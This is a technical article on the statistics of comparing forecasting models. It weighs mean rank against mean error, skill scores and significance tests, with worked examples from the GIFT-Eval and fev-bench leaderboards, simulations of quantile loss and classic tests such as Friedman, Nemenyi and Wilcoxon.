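H-InceptionTime loses the direct comparison with ROCKET but has the better mean rank, because it does slightly better against MultiROCKET and ResNet. Without those two models in the pool, ROCKET leads with a mean rank of 1.92, compared with 1.94 for H-InceptionTime. Results against ResNet are irrelevant to someone choosing between ROCKET and H-InceptionTime.

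### The pairwise comparison matrix

The remedy that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose is a table with a row and a column for each model, which they call the Multiple Comparison Matrix. Each cell compares two models directly and contains three numbers:

- the mean difference in accuracy between them
- the counts of wins, ties and losses
- the p-value of a statistical test on the differences.

For MultiROCKET against ROCKET, the mean difference is 1.19 percentage points, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses. Adding or removing a third model can't change these numbers, so two studies that use the same results on the same datasets will report the same comparison.

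Head-to-head results don't always produce an order for the rows of the matrix. Suppose three models finish in the order X, Y, Z on one task, Y, Z, X on another and Z, X, Y on a third. X beats Y on two of the three tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore sort the models by mean accuracy, which doesn't depend on the other models in the comparison.

That works for classification, where every accuracy lies between 0 and 1. Forecast errors have no common range, so a forecasting version would need a scaled or relative error. The skill score is a natural choice, because adding a model doesn't change the order of the others. In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues calculate two measures for each pair of models: the share of tasks on which one beats the other, and a skill score with one of the two as the baseline.

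A full matrix becomes unreadable as the number of models grows. Five models give 10 pairs, but the 129 entries on GIFT-Eval's leaderboard in September 2026 give 8,256. For papers that propose a new model, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues offer a smaller version with only the new models in the rows and the existing ones in the columns. It shows which existing models the new one beats and by how much, which is what most readers of such a paper want to know.

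### GIFT-Eval's leaderboard

The original paper ranked the models by quantile loss on each of its 97 tasks and averaged each model's ranks. Tasks count equally, so a dataset with three tasks (short, medium and long horizons) has three times the influence of a dataset with one.

The public leaderboard has since changed its rules. According to the update log in Aksu's *GIFT-Eval Time Series Forecasting Leaderboard*, in August 2025 the maintainers added a second mean rank, based on MASE, and a column that shows whether a model's training data included any test data. Visitors can sort by either rank. In the code that idevede's *ADD tempo ensemble* proposed to change in September 2025, the leaderboard put models without leaked test data first by default and ordered them by mean rank on MASE. Model descriptions from July 2026 still refer to two rankings, now called MASE_Rank and WQL_Rank. The leaderboard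 also shows the geometric mean of each model's errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

The code calculates the mean ranks before it sorts the models by leakage. A model that trained on test data therefore appears lower on the page, but the code still ranks every other model against it. Hiding such models with the leaderboard's filter doesn't remove their effect on the mean ranks.

The pool also keeps growing, since the *GIFT-Eval* instructions allow anyone to enter a model by submitting a file with its results on all the tasks. PatchTST's mean rank of 5.72 came from a pool of 21. If its win rate stayed at 76.4% among 129 entries, its mean rank would be 31.2, and strong new models would raise it further. A mean rank copied from a paper therefore can't be interpreted without the list of models it came from. Converting it to a win rate removes the effect of the pool's size, but the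 result still depends on which models are in the pool.

A change in one model's scores can shift other models' ranks. In July 2025, the maintainers corrected the scores of the naive and seasonal naive forecasts. Aksu reports that most rankings stayed the same, but AutoETS and the foundation model Timer each dropped two places and N-BEATS, a neural network, rose one. The errors of those three models had not changed. Some of the movement may be due to the two baselines passing them or falling behind them.

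A claim to first place should also give the date of the leaderboard. Racine.ai describes *RacineCast-1*, a weighted average of forecasts from four public entries, as first on both rankings when added to the leaderboard of 7 July 2026. The company says the same of *RacineCast-1-NC*, a version with two more members, and notes that *RacineCast-1* is first when submitted alone. Both versions give 55% of the weight to the same member, so a model that loses to one will usually lose to the other. With both on the leaderboard, that model's mean rank will rise by nearly twice as much as it would with one.

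Mean rank can't show whether forecasting is improving, because the average rank of M models is always (M + 1) / 2, however good they are. To track progress on GIFT-Eval, geoalgo's *Analysing the trend over time of GiftEval time series benchmark* plots the entries' MASE instead and finds an average improvement of 0.07 a year.

### When mean rank is a reasonable choice

The dependence on the pool does little harm when the pool is fixed. If a company is choosing among ten candidate models, or a competition has a closed list of entrants, no later addition can change the order. The order can still depend on which models are in the pool, so it is worth comparing the top two directly before choosing.

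Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested mean rank with a fixed pool of 50 models on 3,111 series. For each series, they used the first 70% of the observations to choose a model and the last 30% to determine which model was best. Most of their ten selection procedures tested the models on several parts of the earlier data and averaged either the errors or the ranks. They expected averaging ranks to limit the effect of one very bad test period, but also to exaggerate small differences in error.

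The two ways of combining the results performed about equally well. The procedures picked the best of the 50 models only 7% to 10% of the time, but the chosen model's error was on average only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best one's. Because so many models had similar errors, the choice of summary could make little difference. The study also averaged over test periods within one series, where the errors already share a unit. It therefore shows that mean rank can be harmless with a fixed pool of models, but it doesn't test mean rank on datasets whose errors are hard to compare, which is where people most want to use it.

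When new models can be added to the comparison, it is safer to report mean rank or win rate alongside a measure of how large the differences between models are. Shchur and colleagues report a skill score because win rate ignores the size of these differences and changes as new models arrive. Ansari and colleagues add a third number, improvability, which is the average percentage by which a model would have to reduce its error to match the best model on each task. On *fev-bench*, improvability measured with MASE is 4.5% for Chronos-2 and 10.5% for TimesFM 2.5, the next best. Like the percentage difference from the best model, improvability reflects the size of the errors but still depends on which models are compared.

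Authors who publish a mean rank can also make it reproducible by listing the models compared and the date. Racine.ai supplies *RacineCast-1* with a script that recalculates the ranking for any day's leaderboard.

The *BOOM leaderboard* lists mean rank beside two average errors, so readers can see where these measures order models differently. The smallest version of Moirai has a better mean rank than TimesFM 2.0 (4.80 against 5.15) but a worse MASE relative to the naive forecast (0.738 against 0.725).

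## When mean rank and mean error choose different models

The model with the better mean rank can have the higher mean error, even in a comparison of only two models. In the small table, A beats B on three of the four datasets. When only these two models are ranked, A has the better mean rank (1.25 against 1.75), but B has the lower mean error (1.00 against 1.275).

Subtracting B's error from A's on each dataset gives differences of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +1.4. Their mean, +0.275, equals the gap between the two mean errors, so B has the lower mean error. Their median is −0.1, so A has the better mean rank.

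The same reasoning applies to any two models. Let dᵢ be A's error minus B's on series i. A's rank is 1 where dᵢ is negative and 2 where it is positive, so without ties

mean rank of A = 1 + (share of series with dᵢ > 0)

A has the better mean rank when its mean rank is below 1.5. This happens when more than half of the differences are negative, which makes their median negative too. It has the lower mean error when the mean difference is negative.

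If the differences are symmetric, their mean equals their median and the same model wins on both mean rank and mean error. The two measures can choose different models only if the differences are skewed, with a tail long enough to put the mean and the median on opposite sides of zero. A would still win on mean rank if its error on dataset 4 rose from 2.4 to 100, but that error would have to fall below 1.3 for A to win on mean error too.

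Such conflicts are limited because the mean and the median of any set of numbers differ by at most one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the numbers spread around their mean). If the mean difference between two models is larger than the standard deviation of the differences, the same model must win on both the mean and the median. Conflicts therefore arise when two models are close on average or when their differences vary widely from series to series.

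Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe a choice between two models, one of which has a 90% chance of losing by a trivial amount and a 10% chance of winning by a lot. They argue that many people would prefer this model, but its mean rank would be 1.9, worse than the other model's 1.1.

### Rare misses make scores skewed

In their June 2026 paper, Corani and colleagues show that the usual scores for probabilistic forecasts produce this kind of skew. They study the quantile loss, which they call the quantile score. For the 0.99 quantile, a forecast that is too low gets 99 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. A correct forecast, however, is too low only 1% of the time, so most scores are small and a few are very large.

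To measure the skew, they drew 100,000 values from a standard normal distribution and scored the correct forecast on each. They used the usual skewness coefficient, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, and called values above 1 strong and above 5 extreme. The skewness of the scores was 1.0 for the 0.5 quantile, 4.1 for the 0.9 quantile and 18.3 for the 0.99 quantile. For CRPS, which covers all quantile levels, it was 1.9.

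These figures are for single values. A model's score on a series is an average over the test set, and averaging reduces the skew. The remaining skew depends on the length of the test set.

### A simulation in which the right answer is known

Corani and colleagues then compared two models on data simulated from the standard normal distribution. The true model forecasts this distribution. The narrow model forecasts a normal distribution with the same mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 0.85, so it underestimates the spread of the values. They generated 100,000 test sets for each of three lengths (4, 28 and 100 values). Each test set represents one series, and all the series have the same scale, so the scores need no scaling.

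The true model had the lower mean score on every measure and at every length. The table below gives the mean ranks, with the true model first in each cell.

| Test set length | CRPS | 0.9 quantile | 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 / 1.55 | 1.59 / 1.41 | 1.91 / 1.09 |
| 28 | 1.31 / 1.69 | 1.38 / 1.62 | 1.58 / 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.16 / 1.84 | 1.29 / 1.71 | 1.37 / 1.63 |

The wrong model has the better mean rank in three of the nine cells: for the 0.9 quantile at length 4, and for the 0.99 quantile at lengths 4 and 28.

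We can see why from the two forecasts of the 0.99 quantile, which are 2.33 for the true model and 1.98 for the narrow one. When a value falls below 1.98, both forecasts are too high, and the narrow model's loss is smaller by 2 × 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.007. When a value exceeds 2.33, both forecasts are too low, and the narrow model's loss is larger by 2 × 0.99 × 0.35 = 0.69, which cancels its gains on 99 values below 1.98.

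Only 2.4% of values exceed 1.98, so about 91% of the test sets of length 4 contain none. The narrow model wins on all of these, which explains its mean rank of 1.09. At length 28, about 51% of the sets contain no value above 1.98. In about another 7%, a value exceeds 1.98 by too little to outweigh the narrow model's gains on the other values, so the narrow model wins on 58% of the sets. At length 100, only 9% of the sets have no value above 1.98, and the true model wins on 63%.

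The narrow model's expected loss on the 0.99 quantile is about 8% higher than the true model's at any test set length. Adding series of the same length would not correct the mean rank, because the narrow model would still have the lower loss on the same share of them. Only longer test sets help, because each series is then more likely to include some of the rare large losses.

The mean score avoids this problem only if the dataset as a whole is large enough, although Corani and colleagues call it immune. In their simulation, the average score over seven test sets of 4 values is the same as the score on one set of 28. With seven such series, the narrow model would therefore have the lower mean score 58% of the time, and with 25 series, 37% of the time. Datasets with thousands of short series usually contain enough rare misses overall for the mean score to be reliable, but most of the individual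 series contain too few for the mean rank to be.

### The median and the relative score

Other summaries have the same weakness to different degrees. Corani and colleagues also calculated each model's median score over the 100,000 test sets, and a relative score. For the relative score, they divided the narrow model's score by the true model's on each set and combined the ratios. A relative score below 1 favours the narrow model. These are the results for the 0.99 quantile.

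| Test set length | Median score, true model | Median score, narrow model | Relative score of narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.934 |
| 28 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 1.024 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 1.061 |

The median score favours the wrong model at lengths 4 and 28, as the mean rank does. The relative score favours the wrong model only at length 4, but on all three measures. These include CRPS, where the relative score is 0.995 and the mean rank and median both favour the right model.

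Analysts usually combine such ratios with a geometric mean, as the skill score does. At length 4, the narrow model has a relative score of 0.934, or a skill score of 6.6% against the true model, although its expected loss is 8% higher. Its loss is typically about 15% lower than the true model's on a set without a large value, but can be several times as high on a set with one. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of the large ones, so the frequent small gains outweigh them.

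If the analyst takes the ratios series by series, replacing mean rank with a skill score therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. It is safer to average each model's scores over all the series in a task before taking the ratio, so that the rare losses enter both averages at full size.

### Tests on demand data

Corani and colleagues next examined three datasets of intermittent demand. The M5 item series have up to 28 test days. The other two datasets, Auto and RAF, record monthly demand for spare parts. Auto has 3,000 series with up to 6 test months, and RAF has 5,000 with up to 12.

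The simulation compares two distributions for the number of units sold. In the Poisson distribution, the variance always equals the mean. The negative binomial allows a larger variance, so it can assign more probability to sudden spikes in demand. If both have the same mean, the Poisson forecasts for high quantiles are lower than or equal to those of the negative binomial, so the Poisson serves as the narrow model.

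For each dataset, the researchers varied the test set length from one period to the maximum and compared the models by mean rank and by mean scaled score. The two methods agreed on all three datasets for CRPS and for the 0.75 and 0.835 quantiles, and disagreed only at higher quantiles.

| Dataset and quantile | Winner on mean rank | Winner on mean scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| M5, 0.975 | Poisson on short test sets, negative binomial on long ones | Negative binomial |
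| M5, 0.995 | Poisson | Negative binomial |
| Auto and RAF, 0.975 and 0.995 | Poisson | Negative binomial |

Where the table lists a single winner, that model won at every test set length. But the negative binomial's mean rank improved strongly as the test sets grew, and Corani and colleagues expect it would eventually overtake the Poisson in every case.

Arithmetic supports this expectation. A correct forecast of the 0.995 quantile is too low at most once in 200 periods on average, or 0.14 times in 28 days. Most M5 series therefore have no such miss during the test, and the lower forecast ranks better on those series. For the 0.975 quantile, the figure is 0.7 misses in 28 days, which is consistent with the model favoured by mean rank changing within the test period. Over Auto's six months, the figure for that quantile is only 0.15 misses.

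Retailers need good estimates of these high quantiles to decide how much safety stock to hold, as Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues explain in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*. They had already found this conflict on the M5 data. Among many competing methods, a Poisson distribution had a good mean rank at high quantiles but a worse mean scaled score than most. A retailer that chose it for its mean rank would tend to run out of stock more often than planned.

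Nobody knows the true distribution of real sales, so the claim that mean rank picks the wrong model here rests on an assumption. Corani and colleagues take the negative binomial to be the right choice because it does better on longer test sets and earlier research supports it. Independent support on M5 comes from *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021), which cites tests by Ziel in which the negative binomial was the best of seven count distributions for forecasting items in individual stores. However, the Poisson did better on the 0.75 and 0.835 quantiles of M5 by both mean rank and mean scaled score.

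### Does the choice of scale matter?

Corani and colleagues repeated the comparison with three scaling factors to see how much the choice matters. The first is the average one-step change in the training data, which MASE uses. The second is the mean of the training data. The third is the score, on the training data, of a simple probabilistic baseline that forecasts each past value in proportion to how often it occurred.

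The same model won with all three scaling factors, on every dataset, measure and test set length. The percentage difference between the models was also broadly similar, although it tended to grow with the test set length. These results weaken the argument that ranks are safer because they need no scaling factor, but the evidence covers only two models and one kind of data.

Corani and colleagues recommend choosing models by mean scaled score and checking the result with at least two scaling factors. They advise particular caution with mean ranks on high quantiles, and say the mean scaled score is generally more reliable when the two methods conflict. They give no minimum test set length because it depends on both the measure and the data.

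### Conflicts in current benchmarks

Similar conflicts appear in *fev-bench*, where win rate and mean rank give the same order of models. The table shows five of the 21 models that Shchur and colleagues compared on quantile forecasts.

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | 21.0% |
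| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

The statistical ensemble combines several simple forecasting methods, while CatBoost builds many small decision trees. The ensemble has a much higher win rate than CatBoost, but its errors are typically 3% higher (0.793 / 0.770 = 1.03). On single-number forecasts, the ensemble also has a higher win rate than the neural network TFT (47.7% against 45.7%) but a lower skill score (16.4% against 20.5%).

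The ensemble exceeded the time limit on four tasks, where Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive forecast's errors. These tasks only partly explain why the ensemble is ahead of CatBoost on mean rank but behind it on skill score. If the ensemble had done as well on them as on the other 96, its skill score would be 21.5%, still below CatBoost's. The weighting of the tasks matters more. When Shchur and colleagues gave each of the seven application domains the same total weight, the ensemble led CatBoost on skill score too, 21.5% to 20.6%. With equal weight for each group of sampling frequencies, it led 23.2% to 20.5%.

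AutoETS is a clearer case. It has a higher win rate than LightGBM, but its errors are typically 60% larger. It also has a far higher win rate than the seasonal naive forecast, but its errors are typically 27% larger. Win rates alone don't show that AutoETS sometimes fails badly.

The 21 models form 210 pairs, and win rate and skill score put 198 of them in the same order. Seven of the 12 exceptions involve either the statistical ensemble or AutoETS.

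Short test sets are probably not the main cause of these conflicts. Corani and colleagues apply their criticism to *fev-bench*, whose win rate they describe as the share of series on which a model ranks first. Shchur and colleagues in fact count wins against each rival and compare errors on whole tasks, not single series. Even the smallest task has 280 values to forecast (seven series, five forecast origins and eight weeks), and the highest quantile is 0.9. The skew more likely comes from real differences between tasks, with a model failing on some kinds of data and doing reasonably well on others.

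### Power quality and GIFT-Eval

In a study of electricity grids, the conflict between mean rank and mean error also depends on the error measure. *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (Domagk, Feistel and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 716 weekly series of voltage disturbances from the German and Estonian transmission grids. The models trained on 105 weeks of data and forecast the next 52. Prophet, a model that adds together a trend and seasonal patterns, had a mean sMAPE of 21.41%, slightly worse than the seasonal naive forecast's 20.88%. But Prophet's mean rank on sMAPE was clearly better, at 4.3 against 5.15.

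Domagk and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's ranking can be reliable even when the size of its errors varies, and they use it to justify weighting models by rank when combining forecasts. The figures are consistent with Prophet doing better on many series and failing badly on some. But the figures don't show that Prophet beat the seasonal naive forecast on most series, because both mean ranks also depend on how the two models compare with the other six.

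Prophet also had the slightly lower MAE, 4.51 against 4.62. These errors are comparable across series because the data are percentages of the permitted disturbance level. So here, unlike in Corani and colleagues' tests, the choice of scale determines which model has the lower mean error. A grid operator worried about breaching the limits has more reason to use MAE, which measures errors relative to those limits, than sMAPE, which gives extra weight to series far below them.

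The order of the two best models in the study also depends on the measure. STL-ARIMA has the lower mean sMAPE (18.22% against 18.67%), while STL-ES has the better mean rank (3.28 against 3.34). Both differences are small, and either model would be a reasonable choice.

Positions change much more on GIFT-Eval's leaderboard. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, analysed its 128 displayed entries as of 7 September 2026, using MASE. One entry was 43rd on mean rank but 7th on the geometric mean of errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The positions of two others changed by 21 and 15 places. First place also changed, from STRIDE w/ Synapse on mean rank to EXAONE-Forecast-Agent on the geometric mean. With so many entries, a change of 36 places need not reflect a large difference in accuracy.

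*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* compared 13 models on seven groups of series. In three of the groups, the model with the lowest mean MASE did not have the best mean rank, but the mean MASE of the two models differed by less than 2% in each case.

### Being right most often

One argument for mean rank is that some users want the model that is more accurate most often, not the one with the lowest average error. This aim is reasonable if every series matters equally and a large miss is no worse than a small one, as in a contest that pays a fixed prize for the closest forecast. When comparing two models, the share of series on which each beats the other then measures exactly what these users want.

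This aim defeats the purpose of forecasting a high quantile. People ask for a 0.99 quantile because they care about the one case in 100. In the simulation, the narrow model has the lower loss on 91% of the short test sets, but values exceed its 0.99 quantile forecast 2.4% of the time. A warehouse that stocked up to that level would run out more than twice as often as planned.

Mean rank is more useful as a secondary metric. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, reports it beside the skill score to check whether a model's lead comes from very large gains on a few tasks. If so, users can judge whether those tasks resemble their own data.

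### Corrupted data and real failures

The other argument for ranks is that they limit the damage from corrupted series, such as the Danish hydropower series in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*. Every reading in it was zero except one, which was one millionth. The study's conclusion from mean ranks was the same with and without the series.

Ranks also spread influence more evenly across datasets when the data are sound. Sikder and Pillutla examined the 45 pairs of models among GIFT-Eval's top ten. A single dataset supplied more than half of the estimated variance of the difference in 28 pairs when they compared geometric means, but in only 3 when they compared mean ranks. That dataset was most often a solar power dataset, which accounts for eight of the benchmark's 97 tasks.

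But ranks hide a model's real failures as well as faults in the data. On two of the three groups of Wikipedia page views in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, AutoETS had a weighted quantile loss of around 10¹⁴, while most other models were below 1. The data were sound, but the fitted model had become unstable on series with sudden spikes and even forecast negative page views. A ranking by quantile loss would place AutoETS last at worst, however large its loss.

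An analyst can deal with corrupted series directly and still measure the size of the errors. Because of the hydropower series, the study excluded any series with fewer than three distinct values in its input data. That rule removed one series and left AutoETS's failures in the results.

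## Standard deviation, significance tests and confidence intervals

Leading models often differ by only one or two percent on any summary measure, and a slightly different set of tasks could reverse their order. Authors therefore report a standard deviation after a ± sign, a significance test or a confidence interval to show how certain a result is.

### What the ± describes

For n errors with mean m, the standard deviation is

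s = √(((e₁ − m)² + … + (eₙ − m)²) / (n − 1))

A result such as "0.81 ± 0.05" means little until we know which numbers the authors collected.

| Numbers collected | What their standard deviation shows |
|---|---|
| One model's errors after training with different random seeds | How much chance in training affects the result |
| Its errors on the series of one dataset | How unequal the series are |
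| Its errors on several datasets | How unequal the datasets are |
| Its ranks on several datasets | How much its position changes between datasets |

A random seed determines chance elements of training, such as a neural network's starting values. A small spread over seeds shows that the result is repeatable on the same data, but not that the model would outperform the others on different data. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, explains that in a comparison across datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets. Repeated runs only make the score on each dataset more reliable.

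The spread of results across seeds is still worth knowing, but measuring it for large models takes a lot of compute. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, trained a time-series foundation model of standard design to see whether it could match the leading ones. Each training run took about 1,248 GPU-hours, and they trained each version once. For a later experiment, they trained the same configuration again on different hardware. The retrained model's MASE on GIFT-Eval, relative to the seasonal naive forecast, was 0.719, compared with 0.712 for the original. That 1% difference is close to the original model's 1.3% gap to Chronos-2 and larger than its 0.3% gap to TimesFM 2.5.

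Some authors put the standard error after the ± instead. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, and it measures the uncertainty of the mean. If a model's errors on 100 datasets have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. Adding datasets reduces the standard error but not, in general, the standard deviation.

A mean and standard deviation also describe skewed percentages badly. If nine series have a percentage error of 10% and a tenth has 500%, the result is 59% ± 155%. The range this suggests, from −96% to 214%, includes impossible negative values and excludes the 500% error. The median and quartiles, or a plot of all the errors, would be more informative.

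### Comparing models on the same datasets

The standard deviation of a model's own errors is a poor guide to whether that model beats another, because some datasets are hard for every model. In the following example, model X has the lower error on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Model X | Model Y | Y minus X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
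| 4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 1.43 | 1.55 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation | 1.14 | 1.19 | 0.05 |

A paper that reported 1.43 ± 1.14 and 1.55 ± 1.19 would give the impression that the models can't be told apart. The paired differences in the last column show a consistent advantage. Their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

variance of (Y − X) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

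The covariance is large when both models have high errors on the same datasets, and subtracting it removes the variation caused by some datasets being harder for both models. The mean difference of 0.125 has a standard error of 0.05 / √4 = 0.025, so it is five standard errors from zero.

In the small table of models A, B and C, the differences between A and B (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +1.4) have a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of 0.75, which gives a standard error of 0.375. The paired t-test divides the mean by the standard error:

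t = 0.275 / 0.375 = 0.73

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true mean difference is zero, which is the null hypothesis here. With four datasets, a t of 0.73 has a p-value of 0.52, far above the usual limit of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from −0.92 to 1.47, so the table doesn't settle whether A or B has the lower average error.

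A larger error for A on dataset 4 would not change this conclusion, because the standard error would rise almost as fast as the mean difference and t would never reach 1. If A's error were 100 instead of 2.4, t would be 0.996. Demšar lists this sensitivity to outliers among the weaknesses of the t-test. The test also requires normally distributed differences unless there are about 30 datasets or more, and normality is hard to check with fewer.

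The analyst can run the test on the logarithms of relative errors, which are usually less skewed and give the same result whichever model is the base. In the small table, C's errors are typically 18.8% lower than B's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 82% lower to 276% higher.

### The Friedman test and the critical difference

The Friedman test compares several models at once using their mean ranks. Its null hypothesis is that all the models are equivalent, so every order of the models is equally likely on each dataset. For k models with mean ranks R₁, …, Rₖ over N datasets, the statistic is

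χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (R₁² + … + Rₖ² − k(k + 1)² / 4)

It is zero when all the mean ranks are equal and grows as they move apart. In the small table, the mean ranks are 1.75, 2.00 and 2.25, which gives

χ² = 4 × (12.125 − 12) = 0.5

With three models and four datasets, the result would have to reach 6.5 to be significant at the 5% level.

A significant Friedman test shows only that some models differ. To find out which, analysts often use the Nemenyi test. It treats two models as different if their mean ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

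CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

q rises with the number of models because there are more pairs to compare. At the 5% level, it is 1.960 for two models, 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten. For ten models, the critical difference is 1.38 ranks on 97 tasks and would be 0.25 ranks on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition.

Demšar recommended this procedure for machine learning and illustrated it with four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. Their mean ranks were 3.14, 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96. The Friedman test was significant, but the Nemenyi test could not show which versions differed, because the largest gap between mean ranks was 1.18, below the critical difference of 1.25.

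Testing only whether tuning improves on the original version takes three comparisons instead of six, which lowers the critical difference to 1.16. The fully tuned version is then significantly better than the original. The analyst has to choose this question before seeing the results, or the lower threshold no longer gives the stated protection against false positives.

### Multiple comparisons with the best

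According to Corani and colleagues, forecasters call the Friedman test followed by the Nemenyi test "multiple comparisons with the best", or MCB. They usually plot each model's mean rank with an interval around it and look for models whose intervals don't overlap the best model's interval.

Two models' mean ranks differ significantly when their intervals do not overlap, provided each interval extends half a critical difference to either side. Two such intervals separate exactly when the mean ranks are more than one critical difference apart. The R function that Kourentzes and Svetunkov document in *nemenyi* returns intervals that extend a full critical difference each way. With those, two models differ significantly when the mean rank of one lies outside the interval of the other. Requiring the intervals not to overlap would double the threshold.

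Open Forecasting's *Accuracy of forecasting methods* demonstrates MCB on invented errors for four methods and 100 series. Method 2 is significantly worse than Methods 1 and 3, but Method 4 doesn't differ significantly from any of the other three. Two methods can therefore differ significantly from each other even when neither differs significantly from a third.

The article describes MCB as a comparison of medians. The distributions used to generate the errors for Methods 1, 3 and 4 all have a median of 1, so the lack of separation between them in the test is correct in that sense. But Method 4's distribution has occasional large errors and a mean about 5% higher, which matters to anyone whose losses depend on the size of the errors.

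In the article, a regression version of the test did separate Methods 2 and 4 because it used a narrower threshold. Svetunkov's documentation for *rmcb* (2025) now gives the Nemenyi threshold as the default, so authors should state which version they used.

### Testing the M3 competition

The organizers of the M3 competition drew their conclusions from average errors and ranks, without significance tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, tested the main conclusions by comparing each method with the best and with the mean. They found that the methods differed significantly in accuracy and confirmed that more complex methods were not more accurate. But they concluded that the competition had not proved that a combination of methods is more accurate than the methods it combines.

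In *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, Armstrong (2007) objected that this last test made a different comparison from the organizers'. The organizers had compared the combination with its typical component and found that its error was 4.7% lower. Koning and colleagues tested whether the combination was better than all of its components, including the best. Forecasters seldom know in advance which component will be best, so the organizers' comparison is more useful to them.

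Armstrong also lists 30 earlier comparisons of a combined forecast with the typical forecast in the combination. The combined forecast had the lower error in all 30, by 3.4% to 24.2%, with an average of 12.5%. Many of the studies were small and might have failed a significance test on their own, but together they are strong evidence for combining forecasts.

The two sides also disagreed about error measures. Koning and colleagues found a significant relationship among the results of the different measures, and Armstrong feared that readers would conclude that the choice of measure doesn't matter. A significant relationship means only that the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, so two measures can be significantly correlated and still rank different models first.

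Armstrong concludes from this case that researchers should never use significance tests to report findings, and should instead report effect sizes (how large the differences are), confidence intervals and replications. The case is better evidence for stating the null hypothesis clearly, because a confidence interval for the combination's advantage over its best component would have had the same problem as the test.

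### Equal models that test as different

A model's mean rank depends on the other models in the comparison, and so does the result of any test based on it. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that such a test can therefore give a significant difference between two models with identical overall results.

In one example, classifier A is 80% accurate on ten datasets and 50% accurate on ten others, and classifier B is the reverse. Each wins on ten datasets, their mean accuracies are equal, and a test comparing only these two gives a p-value of 1. The example then adds three more classifiers, C, D and E.

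| Datasets | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| First ten | B, E, D, C, A |
| Last ten | E, D, A, B, C |

On the first ten datasets, all three new models rank between B and A, so A is four places behind B. On the last ten, none ranks between them, and A is one place ahead of B. The mean ranks are 4.0 for A and 2.5 for B. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so it is statistically significant.

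Additional models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, Benavoli and colleagues drew A's scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and B's from one with mean 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. When they compared the two alone, the test had a power of 0.94, meaning it detected the difference in 94% of simulations. With three much better models added to the comparison, the power of the mean-ranks test was 0.046.

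The three extra models almost never come between A and B, so the gap between their mean ranks stays the same. But the formula now has k = 5 instead of k = 2, which multiplies the threshold by √5. With two models, B needs to win on 15 of the 20 datasets. With five, B has to win on all 20, which it does less than 5% of the time.

The critical difference in mean rank grows with the number of models compared. On a leaderboard with 129 entries and 97 tasks, two models' mean ranks would need to be about 24 places apart for the difference to be significant. If only two models are compared, the critical difference is 0.2, which corresponds to one model winning on about 60% of the tasks.

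With real results, too, whether two models differ significantly can depend on which other models are in the comparison. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They tested naive Bayes against a more elaborate version, hidden naive Bayes, alongside each possible pair of the other five classifiers. The difference between the two versions was significant in seven of the ten pools.

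They also point out that the Nemenyi test's threshold assumes every order of the models is equally likely, even though analysts run the test only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption. If one model clearly differs from the rest, the test no longer guarantees the stated limit on false positives among the others.

### The sign test and the Wilcoxon test

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair with a method that uses only the results of those two models. The sign test counts wins. If two models are equally likely to win on any dataset, the number of wins follows the same distribution as the number of heads in N coin tosses. For larger N, a model is significantly better at the 5% level if its wins reach

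N / 2 + 1.96 × √N / 2

The formula is approximate. Demšar treats 11 wins in 14 datasets as significant on this basis, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057.

The sign test assumes that the datasets are independent and that the differences come from the same distribution, but it does not assume a particular shape for that distribution. It has low power because it ignores the size of the differences.

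The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses some of that information. The analyst ranks the differences by absolute size, from smallest to largest, and adds up the ranks separately for each model's wins. If the smaller sum is low enough, the difference is significant. In Demšar's comparison of C4.5 with and without one tuned setting, the sums were 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less, so the difference was significant.

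In the small table, the three differences of 0.1 in A's favour each get rank 2, and B's win by 1.4 gets rank 4. The rank sums are 6 for A and 4 for B, which is far from significant. With only four datasets, neither test could give a p-value below 0.125, even if one model won on all of them.

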